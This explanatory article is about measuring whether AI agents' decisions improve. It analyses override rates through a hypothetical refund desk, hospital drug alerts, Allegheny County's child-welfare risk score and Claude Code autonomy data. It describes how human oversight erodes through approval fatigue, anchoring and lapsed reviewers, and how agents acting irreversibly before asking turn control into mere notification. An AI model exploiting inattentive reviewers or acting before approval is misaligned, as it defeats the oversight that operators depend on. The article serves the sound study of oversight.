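# Tracking whether AI agents' decisions improve: overrides, confidence, latency and the use of precedent

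## What operators record, and why an override rate is ambiguous

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over several steps. It reads documents, queries databases and calls other software, then acts or recommends an action. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use agents for recurring decisions, such as whether to pay a claim or accept a software change. An AI-run process is a recurring stream of decisions that an agent makes or prepares, with people able to step in.

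The easiest way for operators to track whether an agent's decisions are improving is to record how often people overrule it. If that rate falls from about ten per cent to about four over a year, it could mean that the agent has improved, as most managers would conclude, or that the agent has not improved and the people checking its decisions have stopped reading them.

### The refund desk and its log

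An imaginary online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The shop's AI agent reads the message, the order history, the photographs and the refund policy, then proposes a full refund, a partial refund or no refund. A clerk sees the proposal and either accepts or replaces it. The payment system carries out whichever decision is in place at the end of the day.

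The decision log contains the inputs to each such decision, the agent's answer, the final answer, the reviewer, the times and the later outcome. That outcome might be a complaint, a disputed card payment, or a kettle reported as cracked that comes back intact.

Operators can easily leave out the version of the policy that applied to a decision. *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a memory shared by people and agents, notes that organisations usually change a decision by writing a new document and leaving the old one in place. A policy set in March, revised in June and reversed in September survives as three documents. Unless the log includes dates, nobody can work out in December whether a refusal in July was a mistake.

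Uneventful cases also go missing from logs. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to measure how far staff have taken up AI tools. It joins usage records to a list of everyone who has access, because people who never open the tool generate no rows. Similarly, if a shop's refund log holds only the overrides, the shop can count disagreements but can't calculate an override rate, because the log omits the decisions that weren't overridden.

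### What an operator can plot

Decision quality is the share of decisions that are right by some standard outside the agent. The shop can compute it for the agent's answers or for the final answers after review, and the two figures can differ a good deal. Both are hard to obtain because outcomes arrive late and unevenly. Customers complain when the shop wrongly refuses them but not when it wrongly pays them. Many operators fall back on human judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, 74 per cent of which rely primarily on human evaluation. If the same people evaluate the agent and review its daily output, a lapse in their attention spoils both the measurement and the review.

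An override occurs when a person replaces or reverses the agent's decision. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of agent decisions that a person could have overridden. The denominator therefore excludes irreversible actions that the agent commits before it asks, such as refunds that have already left the shop's bank account by the time a clerk sees them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes this kind of exchange as notification rather than control. It also observes that the errors people can catch depend on what they review. Someone who approves a general plan cannot spot an error in a detail, and someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

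Escalation means handing a case to a person before any decision takes effect. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three ways this can start. A rule can require it in advance, for example for any refund above £200 in the shop. The agent can ask for help when it is unsure. Or the orchestrator, the software that coordinates several agents, can call in a person when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost.

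Agent latency, the time an agent takes to decide, is separate from review time, the time a person then spends before accepting or overriding the decision. Review time is less reliable because computers usually record only when a screen is opened and closed. In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months observing a company's telephone helpline for personnel questions. In the call they analyze in detail, the helpline worker closes the record of the previous call only after the next caller has begun to explain her problem. Anyone timing the work from those records would attribute the start of her call to the previous one.

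Confidence is the agent's stated or computed probability that a decision is right, and calibration is how closely that probability matches the observed share of right decisions. If a well-calibrated agent makes 200 refund decisions with 90 per cent confidence in each, about 180 will be right.

The last quantity is the citation rate, the share of decisions in which the agent names at least one precedent. A precedent is a stored past decision that the system retrieves to guide a new one, such as an earlier case of a cracked kettle from the same supplier. The citation rate counts only mentions. The influence rate measures whether the precedent made a difference, by taking the share of sampled decisions that change when the operator withholds it.

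### Who is doing the learning

"Learning" in an organisation has an older meaning than the one in machine learning. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of the sociological research, describes organisations as learning by "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". Routines here include rules, forms, procedures and habits. They remain after the people who worked them out have left, so a new clerk can learn the lesson without having lived through the history. Such lessons come from organisational memory, a term that later writers usually trace to a 1991 review by Walsh and Ungson. It means, roughly, whatever an organisation keeps of its past that can bear on a present decision. Walsh and Ungson place it in people, procedures, structures and culture, among other places. Ackerman and Halverson complain that the review cites no empirical studies,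 but what they saw on the helpline fits the idea of a scattered memory. In the first few exchanges of one call, the worker used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper.

The override rate in the refund shop can change for at least three reasons, and the rate alone doesn't show which one is responsible. The agent can change because the shop installs a newer model, rewrites the agent's instructions or adds precedents. The clerks can change because they learn the agent's typical mistakes or lose the habit of looking for them. The written procedures can also change. Suppose clerks keep overriding refusals for goods returned a day late, and the manager eventually adds a three-day grace period to the policy. Those overrides stop because the organisation has learned from them, even though the model and the clerks haven't changed.

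Some overrides are one-off exceptions that an agent should not learn from. For example, a clerk may pay a refund that the policy forbids, as a kindness to a customer of twenty years. Levitt and March note that organisations sometimes declare that such exceptions are not precedents, which lets them be flexible without changing the rule for later cases. A log needs a field to mark these exceptions. Otherwise the override counts as an agent error, and the agent may later retrieve it as an example to follow.

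### The arithmetic of an override rate

Leave those exceptions aside, and every override has one of two origins. Either the agent was wrong and the reviewer caught it, or the agent was right and the reviewer overruled it anyway. Three quantities settle how many there are of each:

- *e*, the agent's error rate: the share of its decisions that are wrong;
- *d*, the detection rate: the share of the agent's errors that reviewers catch and override;
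- *f*, the false-override rate: the share of the agent's *right* decisions that reviewers override.

Wrong decisions make up a share *e* of the total, and reviewers override a share *d* of them. Right decisions make up the remaining 1 − *e*, and reviewers override a share *f* of those. The override rate *O* is therefore

*O* = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

A missed error is a wrong agent decision that the reviewer accepted. As a share of all decisions, missed errors come to

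*e*·(1 − *d*)

The shop starts with an agent that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and clerks who catch 80 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrule 2 per cent of its right answers. The override rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 9.8 per cent, and missed errors are 2 per cent of decisions. The other two columns of the table show two versions of the following year, one in which the agent has improved and the clerks work as before, and one in which the agent makes as many mistakes as ever and the clerks have largely stopped checking.

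| | Start | A year later: agent improved | A year later: reviewers lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error rate *e* | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Detection rate *d* | 80% | 80% | 35% |
| False-override rate *f* | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Override rate *O* | 9.8% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Missed errors | 2.0% | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Share of overrides in which the agent was wrong | 82% | 55% | 80% |

At 1,000 requests a week, the manager sees 43 overrides in one version and 44 in the other, a difference well within normal weekly variation. But the first version has 6 missed errors a week and the second has 65.

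The last row, override accuracy, is a trap of its own. An operator who distrusts the raw rate might well pull out the overrides and check whether the clerks were right to make them. In the lapsed version they were right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as at the start, because clerks who have stopped looking still catch the glaring cases. In the improved version the figure drops to 55 per cent. Nothing has happened to the clerks there. The agent simply makes fewer mistakes to catch, while they go on overruling about the same number of right answers. So a check confined to the overrides makes the healthy process look worse than the failing one. (The 55 per cent does carry some news. If overruling a right answer always produces a wrong one, review in the improved shop removes 24 errors a week and introduces 19, which is not much return on the clerks' time.)

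Solving the equation for the agent's error rate gives *e* = (*O* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*), which has one observed number, *O*, and three unknowns. If the override rate is 4.4 per cent and *f* is 1 per cent, the agent is wrong 4.3 per cent of the time when reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, 6.9 per cent when they catch half, and about 18 per cent when they catch a fifth.

The override rate also gives a weaker warning after the lapse, because it changes in proportion to *d* − *f*, which falls from 0.78 to 0.34. If the agent in the lapsed shop deteriorates until it is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, the override rate rises from 4.4 to 7.8 per cent. That is still lower than in the first year, when the agent made half as many mistakes. Missed errors, meanwhile, reach 13 per cent of all cases.

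### Why detection does not hold still

This ambiguity matters because reviewers may not catch a constant share of errors over time. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. One described checking at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". In the experiment that followed, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code with a defect that the automatic checks exposed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted faulty work when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases after running generic checks that could not have revealed the problem.

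The interviews are self-reports and the experiment did not follow anyone for a year, so the fall from 80 to 35 per cent in the refund example remains an assumption. Other work makes at least the direction plausible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. It also notes that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. The refund clerk always sees the agent's proposal first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls review that has become reflexive "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure slips through.

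Over-reliance means accepting agent decisions that the person could and should have rejected, and it need not come from inattention either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that real oversight requires, among other conditions, that people judged on throughput can override the agent without harming their careers. If an office expects forty cases an hour from each clerk and asks for a written reason with every override, some clerks will notice an error and let it go. These errors count as misses in the detection rate, but more training in spotting errors would not help much.

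Even when the agent improves, clerks may catch a smaller share of its remaining errors, because the detection rate is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose that at the start the agent makes 10 errors per hundred decisions. Eight are obvious, and clerks catch 90 per cent of those; two are subtle, and clerks catch 40 per cent of those. The average is 80 per cent, as in the table. A better model then removes seven of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The agent's error rate falls to 3 per cent, as in the table's good year, but clerks who are exactly as careful as before now catch only 57 per cent of the errors. Missed errors fall from 2.0 to 1.3 per cent of decisions, instead of to the 0.6 per cent that 80 per cent detection would give. Dissanayake and colleagues' contrast between visible and silent defects suggests that this could happen with any agent whose makers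 fix the conspicuous failures first.

The override rate can also change because the case mix, meaning the proportions of easy and hard cases in a period, changes. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 weekly requests are ordinary, with an agent error rate of 4 per cent, and 250 are difficult, with an error rate of 28 per cent, which again gives 100 errors. A new rule then escalates 200 of the difficult requests to senior staff. The agent decides the remaining 800 and gets 44 wrong. If the rates of detection and false overrides are the same as at the start, the override rate drops from 9.8 to 6.3 per cent in the week the rule takes effect, although the agent is no better on any given request and the clerks are no less alert.

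Drift is any change over time in the cases, the agent or the reviewers that makes earlier measurements a poor guide. It is hard for the people involved to notice. Levitt and March call it "superstitious learning" when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how actions and outcomes are linked. A manager who rewrote the agent's instructions in spring and sees fewer overrides by autumn will tend to credit the instructions, even if drift caused the fall, and will probably impose them on the next process too. Changing the instructions every month doesn't solve the problem. Levitt and March warn that frequent small changes alter a situation before anyone has had time to understand it, and are likely to produce random drift rather than improvement.

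A mistaken reading can also perpetuate itself. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility of a loop in which training on human feedback reinforces poor oversight. This could easily happen in the shop if someone used last year's accepted decisions as examples of good work, because the missed errors would be among them.

Usage figures for AI tools are ambiguous in a similar way. Young simulated two groups of employees with almost the same share of regular users, at least 98 per cent in each. In one group about a quarter had gone on to deep, sustained use, while in the other nobody had. Young adds that when agents run without a person starting each task, usage can decline along the same curve whether an organisation is delegating successfully or abandoning the tool. The simulation shows that such pairs are possible but not how common they are, and Young acknowledges that the method's thresholds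 have not been tested on real data.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* asks evaluators of human oversight to measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and how well things recover afterwards, rather than just noting that an approval step exists, as is usual. The first two correspond closely to *d* and *f*, which cannot be worked out from *O* alone. Operators might estimate them by getting a second opinion from someone who has not seen the agent's answer, slipping a known mistake into the queue, or switching the agent off for a while. Each of these takes time or money, but some operators already hold data that would serve. A shop manager looking at 4.4 per cent needs to know which extra evidence would tell the good year from the bad one.

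## Do overrides correct errors? Hospital drug alerts and public-sector risk scores

Hospitals and public agencies were recording how people overrule automated advice well before language models existed, and researchers have since checked who was right. The advice came from fixed rules or statistical models rather than AI agents, but a doctor or child-welfare worker who receives it is in much the same position as the refund clerk.

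### What happens when a prescribing alert fires

Suppose a doctor uses the hospital's electronic health record to order ibuprofen for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The software checks the order against a database of drug interactions and the patient's details, such as allergies, weight, kidney function and current medicines. The order matches a rule, because the two drugs together can cause bleeding, and the software shows an alert. If the alert is interruptive, the doctor can't go on until she responds. She can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and prescribe ibuprofen anyway. Some systems make her pick a reason for the override from a menu.

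The best-known figures on how doctors respond to drug safety alerts come from a 2006 review of 17 papers by van der Sijs and three co-authors. In most of the studies, doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts, but they overrode only 27 per cent of alerts for serious overdoses. Later counts are no lower. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95 per cent of 4.4 million alerts, often without giving a reason. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports an override rate of 92 per cent for 7,098 interaction alerts and notes that such rates have stayed high for twenty years.

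These rates are far above the refund shop's 10 per cent partly because the refund agent proposes something for every request, whereas alert software responds only when a rule matches. In one large outpatient sample, 7.9 per cent of medication orders triggered an alert. Override statistics therefore omit any dangerous order that matches no rule. Van der Sijs cites a test of community pharmacy programs on 16 important drug interactions, in which the weakest program detected 44 per cent of the clinically important cases and the best 88 per cent.

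The override rate also depends on how hard it is to refuse an alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, published since 2025, describes a hospital whose software has three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54 per cent, and reminders stopped 1 per cent (517 of 52,146). The levels cover different problems, so the interface can't explain the whole gap. Still, an operator who moves a category of alert from "warning" to "reminder" should expect a much higher override rate, even with the same doctors and patients.

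A doctor who appears to accept an alert may still override it later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) found that many doctors who had apparently accepted an alert later prescribed the same thing again, so it counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A log of only the first response would show those doctors as having taken the advice.

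### Checking overrides one at a time

In a study of outpatient prescribing published in 2014, researchers used patients' charts to judge whether overrides of drug alerts were reasonable. Prescribers had overridden 52.6 per cent of 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. The researchers drew a subset of 600 overrides, wrote criteria for each type of alert, revised the criteria until they agreed, and applied them to the charts. They judged 53 per cent of these overrides appropriate.

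That average is close to useless, because the types of alert differed so much. Doctors overrode 77.4 per cent of allergy alerts and 78.0 per cent of renal alerts, which recommend a change because of a patient's poor kidney function. A dashboard would show the two as equally unpopular. But the reviewers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, and only 12 per cent of the renal ones. Multiplying the rates gives the picture for every hundred alerts:

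| Per 100 alerts | Overridden, appropriately | Overridden, inappropriately | Accepted, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 71 | 6 | 23 |
| Renal | 9 | 69 | 22 |

If an appropriate override means that the alert was wrong for that patient, the table sets limits on what share of alerts were wrong and what share of correct alerts doctors overrode. An override rate alone shows neither. At least 71 per cent of the allergy alerts were wrong, and more if some of the accepted ones were wrong too. At most 31 per cent of the renal alerts were wrong, even if every accepted one was. Doctors overrode at least 69 of every 91 correct renal alerts, or about three quarters. So the hospital needs better allergy alerts, and it needs to find out why its doctors override correct renal alerts. The limits are wide because nobody reviewed the alerts that doctors accepted. Reviewing a sample of those would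 narrow the limits with little extra work.

Overrides of renal alerts were no more often appropriate on hospital wards. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) studied a 793-bed teaching hospital over three years. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* that doctors there overrode 73.3 per cent of alerts. About 60 per cent of those overrides were appropriate, but only 2.2 per cent of renal alert overrides were.

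*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* (2013) gives some reason not to judge doctors by their override rates. The researchers examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts from primary care practices, of which doctors had accepted 40 per cent. They then reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and found that 338 of the 496 (about 68 per cent) were appropriate. There was no comparison sample of clinicians who overrode less often, so the figure can't show whether the heavy overriders were better or worse than their colleagues, but it does show that a high personal rate is poor evidence of carelessness. The inappropriate overrides included drug combinations that put patients at risk of disturbed heart function or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

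An override can also be "appropriate" when the alert was correct. Van der Sijs gives the example of a doctor who has no good alternative and means to monitor the patient. In one study in the 2006 review, the reviewers agreed with doctors in 95.6 per cent of the cases where the doctors had overridden a *valid* alert. An operator who calculates override accuracy needs to decide beforehand how to count such cases. Counting them as agent errors makes the alert look worse than it is, while counting them as errors by the person who overrode it makes conscientious doctors look negligent.

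Some overrides aren't disagreements. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, also published since 2025, studies an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it fired. In 650 of those overrides, or 88 per cent, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. In a log with a single field for "overridden", these postponed decisions would look the same as rejections of the advice.

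Three studies in the 2006 review followed patients after an override, and their results don't support treating a high override rate as a sign of a high injury rate. They found adverse events in 2.3, 2.5 and 6 per cent of cases, and their override rates were 57, 90 and 80 per cent respectively. An override was therefore about as likely to precede harm in the study with a 90 per cent override rate as in the one with a 57 per cent rate. Three figures can't establish much, though, because the alerts differed from study to study and some of the harm would have happened anyway.

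### Alert fatigue pushes the rate up

Alert fatigue occurs when too many alerts have used up a person's time and attention, so that she ignores important ones along with the rest. In one survey that van der Sijs cites, 22 per cent of general practitioners admitted to overriding interaction alerts without checking them. According to a more recent paper, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding a habit, which then carries over to true alarms.

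The time doctors spend on alerts is consistent with this. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month on the wards and took up about 71 hours of staff effort. That is an average of just under five seconds per alert, enough to recognise a familiar window and close it but hardly enough to look anything up.

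Tired clerks at the refund desk override less often, but a tired doctor overrides more, because overriding the alert is the quickest way to get her order through. If she overrides every alert, her detection rate and false-override rate are both 100 per cent, and the override rate carries no information about the alerts. Before interpreting a trend in the override rate, an operator has to know whether people accept or override by default when they stop thinking.

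A five-year record from one site, dating from before 2000, fits that pattern. The override rate rose from 49 to 73 per cent for definite drug-allergy alerts and from 54 to 80 per cent for possible ones. The rates alone can't show whether compliance declined, as Van der Sijs concludes, or the alerts got worse, for instance because nobody had cleaned up the allergy lists. The 2006 review also found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, though there were few studies to compare.

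A newer series shows no such decline. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 40, 36, 34, 38 and 40 per cent of the alerts in successive years from 2020 to 2024, with no significant difference between years.

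Although the overall rate was flat, override rates varied widely between groups. Emergency doctors overrode 4 per cent of these alerts and rheumatologists 57 per cent. Doctors overrode 60 per cent of alerts for patients who had already had such a painkiller, but only about 4 per cent for those who had not (37 of 949, calculated from the published counts). Presumably they saw little reason to stop a drug that the patient had taken without trouble, though a pharmacologist would have to judge whether that reasoning was sound. A change in the case mix, here the share of patients who had taken such a painkiller before, would move the override rate more than any likely change in the doctors' behaviour.

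### Using overrides to repair the alerts

Even if doctors override an alert nine times in ten, a hospital may not be able to switch it off safely. van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists which of the most overridden interaction alerts could safely be switched off. Doing so for the whole hospital was problematic because doctors differed in what they knew about drugs and departments differed in which patients they routinely monitored, so an alert that was redundant on one ward could matter on another. Going by the outpatient figures, a hospital that removed its most overridden alerts would also lose the renal alerts along with the allergy alerts, even though the renal alerts were mostly right.

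Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) in Nashville instead used override data as a starting point for review. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme called Clickbusters, which ran for two rounds of about three months in 2020. The hospital's 419 active alerts fired 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted 1.5 per cent of firings. Many alerts did not interrupt staff, who could leave them unanswered. Staff accepted 9.1 per cent of the 42,982 firings that did interrupt someone.

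The organisers ranked alerts by burden, which they calculated as the number of weekly firings plus ten times the number of interruptive overrides. The group of flu-vaccination alerts, with 39,740 firings and 6,681 such overrides, scored 106,550. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists then volunteered to take on an alert and work through ten steps, with gift cards and a golden mouse for the winners. They read the alert's logic and history, looked at who accepted it and who didn't, reviewed a random sample of firings and the comments people had left while overriding, wrote to the colleagues who received it most, and checked the clinical evidence. After that, they proposed a change, discussed it with those responsible, tested it and monitored the results after release.

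Twenty-four people reviewed 84 alerts. They switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. Weekly firings fell by 71,227, or about 15 per cent, after an adjustment for changes in how often the untouched alerts fired. Most of the drop, 40,813 firings, came from a single alert about chronic care management that one primary care doctor had noticed was unnecessary. VUMC's own news report (2022) calls all 71,227 firings interruptive, which can't be right, because there were only 42,982 interruptive firings a week to begin with.

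McCoy and colleagues measured success by alert firings avoided rather than harm avoided. A cut of this size would barely change the acceptance rate, which would have risen from 1.5 to about 1.8 per cent even if nobody had ever accepted any of the removed firings. The volunteers learned reasons for the overrides, which led to narrowing an alert about bronchiolitis in children and replacing a pop-up about children's blood pressure with a mark beside the reading.

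*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists alerts with design faults, including one meant for hospital admissions that also fires when an outpatient clinician opens the record. Every override of such a misfire is correct, and training clinicians would not reduce these overrides. *Why do users override alerts* (2024) uses a language model to summarise the comments that clinicians type when overriding, which would spare volunteers some of the reading. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) report in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* that staff from several professions at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany evaluated the hospital's medication software and adapted it to local practice before putting it into use.

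### Allegheny County: a fault that tested the reviewers

Chart reviews depend on someone deciding afterwards what the right answer was. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault provided a different standard. Workers on the county's hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect decide whether to screen each call in, which means a social worker will investigate the family, or screen it out. They hear the caller's account and can look up hundreds of items in the county's records. In August 2016 the county added a risk score from 1 to 20 that summarizes those records.

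De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain how the county calculates the risk score. Two statistical models, trained on calls from 2010 to 2014, estimate the probability that the authorities will place a child outside the home and the probability that someone will call about the child again. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with about a twentieth of cases at each score. The worker sees the highest score across both models and all the children in the call. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still screen it out, but only with a supervisor's approval.

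Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries were sometimes returning zeros instead of a family history. As a result, some of the scores workers saw were too low and others too high, though most were off by little or nothing. The county disclosed the fault, and the researchers recalculated what each score should have been. They could then compare calls with similar displayed scores, some correct and some wrong, to see whether workers treated them differently.

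They used decisions from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out calls without a score, calls the law requires the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls in which a worker had a choice.

The workers responded to the tool by changing which calls they screened in. The overall share stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county investigates as many calls as it has staff for. Among calls whose recalculated score put them in the mandatory group, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent. The increase happened in the month of the launch and lasted through the 17 months of later data.

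They did not follow it blindly either. They screened in 66 per cent of the calls that showed the mandatory label, and 57 per cent of those that showed it by mistake. So they overrode 34 per cent of all the labels and 43 per cent of the wrong ones, which is the detection rate for this kind of error in the terms of the refund shop. The false-override rate was somewhere below 34 per cent. The county could have read the 34 per cent off its own log at any time, but it needed the recalculated scores to separate overrides of wrong labels from overrides of correct ones.

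The gap was much wider for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They screened in about the same share of calls that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score they had seen, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Workers were much less consistent about scores that were too high. Outside the top group of scores, an inflated score made little difference to how often they screened a call in.

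This is good evidence that experienced people can correct a bad score, with two qualifications. First, "wrong" here means different from the recalculated score, but even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a child, and a worker can have good reason to depart from it. Second, workers who formed their own view from the call and the records would produce much the same pattern without ever suspecting the score, and that may be closer to what happened. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still open the records, where the family history was intact, and that they had learned the job before the score existed. People hired since then might not have the habit of checking the records, and the study can't show what they would do.

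The workers also seem to have corrected many individual cases without recognising the underlying fault, though their decisions showed signs of it. They screened in around 30 per cent of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, but hardly any of the calls whose recalculated scores were equally low. As with the misfiring hospital alerts, the overrides were most useful as a reason to investigate. An analyst who had asked why workers were screening in so many supposedly low-risk families might have found the broken queries sooner.

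### When people override good advice

The Allegheny workers had information that was missing from the score. Where people have no such advantage, their overrides may reflect little more than personal preference. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research on the risk scores that judges see before deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial. Reformers had expected these scores to bring a sharp and lasting drop in detention. The studies found a much smaller drop or none, in large part because judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. A 2019 working paper by Alex Albright found that in Kentucky, the gap in detention between black and white defendants grew after judges received the scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often when the defendant was black. A statewide override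 rate would not show either pattern because it averages across counties and defendants.

Albright used court records, and judges know things about a case that researchers don't. An experiment by researchers at the European Commission, published in 2024, removed that uncertainty. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided without AI. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" system that ignored both. Participants who saw grades knew which kind of system had produced them.

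They followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very often. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice, so their overrides did more harm than good on the measure that set their pay. The advice did affect their choices between men and women. People working without it favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

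Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants beforehand what kind of applicant they preferred. Those preferences still influenced the choices people made with the fair system, but no more than they influenced choices made without any AI. People who overrode the fair system were in effect moving partway back to the choices they would have made alone. An operator who counted those overrides as corrections and trained the next version on them would introduce the biases that the designers had left out.

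Having people decide before they see the advice is a more direct way to find out what they would have done without it than asking for their preferences. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), argue that neither the rate at which people agree with an AI system nor the rate at which they switch to its answer is enough to judge its effect. A doctor who agrees with the system may have reached the same diagnosis unaided. They therefore compare the clinician's initial answer, the system's advice and the final answer in each case. If the clinician was right and the advice wrong, keeping the first answer is a successful override and switching is over-reliance. If the clinician was wrong and the advice right, switching is a rescue and keeping the first answer is a missed chance.

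They applied such measures to four sets of diagnostic tasks, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81 per cent, but the effect on the quality of decisions varied widely. For MRI scans, clinicians held on to their first answers so firmly that they lost much of the possible benefit. The method needs a first answer in every case, which is easier to require in a study than on a ward. A hospital, or a shop that handles refunds, could collect first answers for a small random share of its cases.

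### Outcomes for the option nobody chose

Operators often can't find out later who was right, because a decision usually determines which outcome they can see. In Allegheny, the social worker who investigates a call decides whether the family should receive services, and that decision is the closest thing to an outcome. After the launch, social workers accepted 21 per cent of investigated calls for services, up from 18 per cent. Since the county screened in about 45 per cent of calls in both periods, the same number of visits led to roughly 95 new cases per thousand calls instead of 81, which looks like better targeting.

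But about 550 of every thousand calls led to no visit, and the data can't show how many of those children needed help. The same gap affects the study's most encouraging result. Among screened-in calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers accepted more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. That suggests the workers were right about the underestimated calls they screened in, but there is no evidence on the ones they screened out.

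Each process leaves different outcomes unobserved. A judge finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only by releasing him. When a doctor overrides a drug alert and gives the drug, any harm may show up in the patient's chart. If she accepts the alert and cancels the order, nobody learns whether the drug would have hurt the patient. A hospital can therefore count the overrides that ended badly but not the accepted alerts that prevented harm, so a review based on harm alone will tend to undervalue good alerts.

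Reviewers who read charts can judge both accepted and overridden alerts if they are given both, but their judgments are expert opinions, not outcomes. The Allegheny researchers could compare workers' choices with a recalculated score for every call, including calls that nobody investigated. In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, applicants had already taken a timed addition test that stood in for the job, or had already decided how much of a loan to repay, before any professional chose between them. The researchers therefore had results for rejected applicants too and could calculate what following the advice would have earned, although the tasks were artificial. An operator who plants an error in a real queue also knows the right answer before the reviewer sees the case.

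## Claude Code: how approvals and interruptions change with experience

Programmers who work with a coding agent can choose how many of its decisions they see, and many choose to see fewer as they get used to the tool. The fullest published record of this is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studies the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic was studying its own product, since it makes both Claude Code and Claude, the language model behind it. Its researchers could not read the sessions for privacy reasons, so Claude did much of the classifying.

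### What Anthropic counted

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to find out why customers can't log in. The agent reads the code, edits two files, runs the tests and reports back. Anthropic calls this a turn. It begins when the agent starts work and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. The programmer's reply starts another turn, and the whole exchange is a session.

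During the study period, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Full auto-approval means the user has turned these requests off. She can still interrupt the agent, which means stopping it in the middle of a turn.

| Measure | Unit | Earlier or newer users | Later or experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval | Share of sessions | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
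| Interruption | Share of turns | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| 99.9th-percentile turn length | Minutes | Under 25 (late September 2025) | Over 45 (early January 2026) |
| Interventions by Anthropic's own staff | Number per session | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

The approval and interruption figures compare people with different amounts of experience, whereas the turn lengths and staff interventions compare dates.

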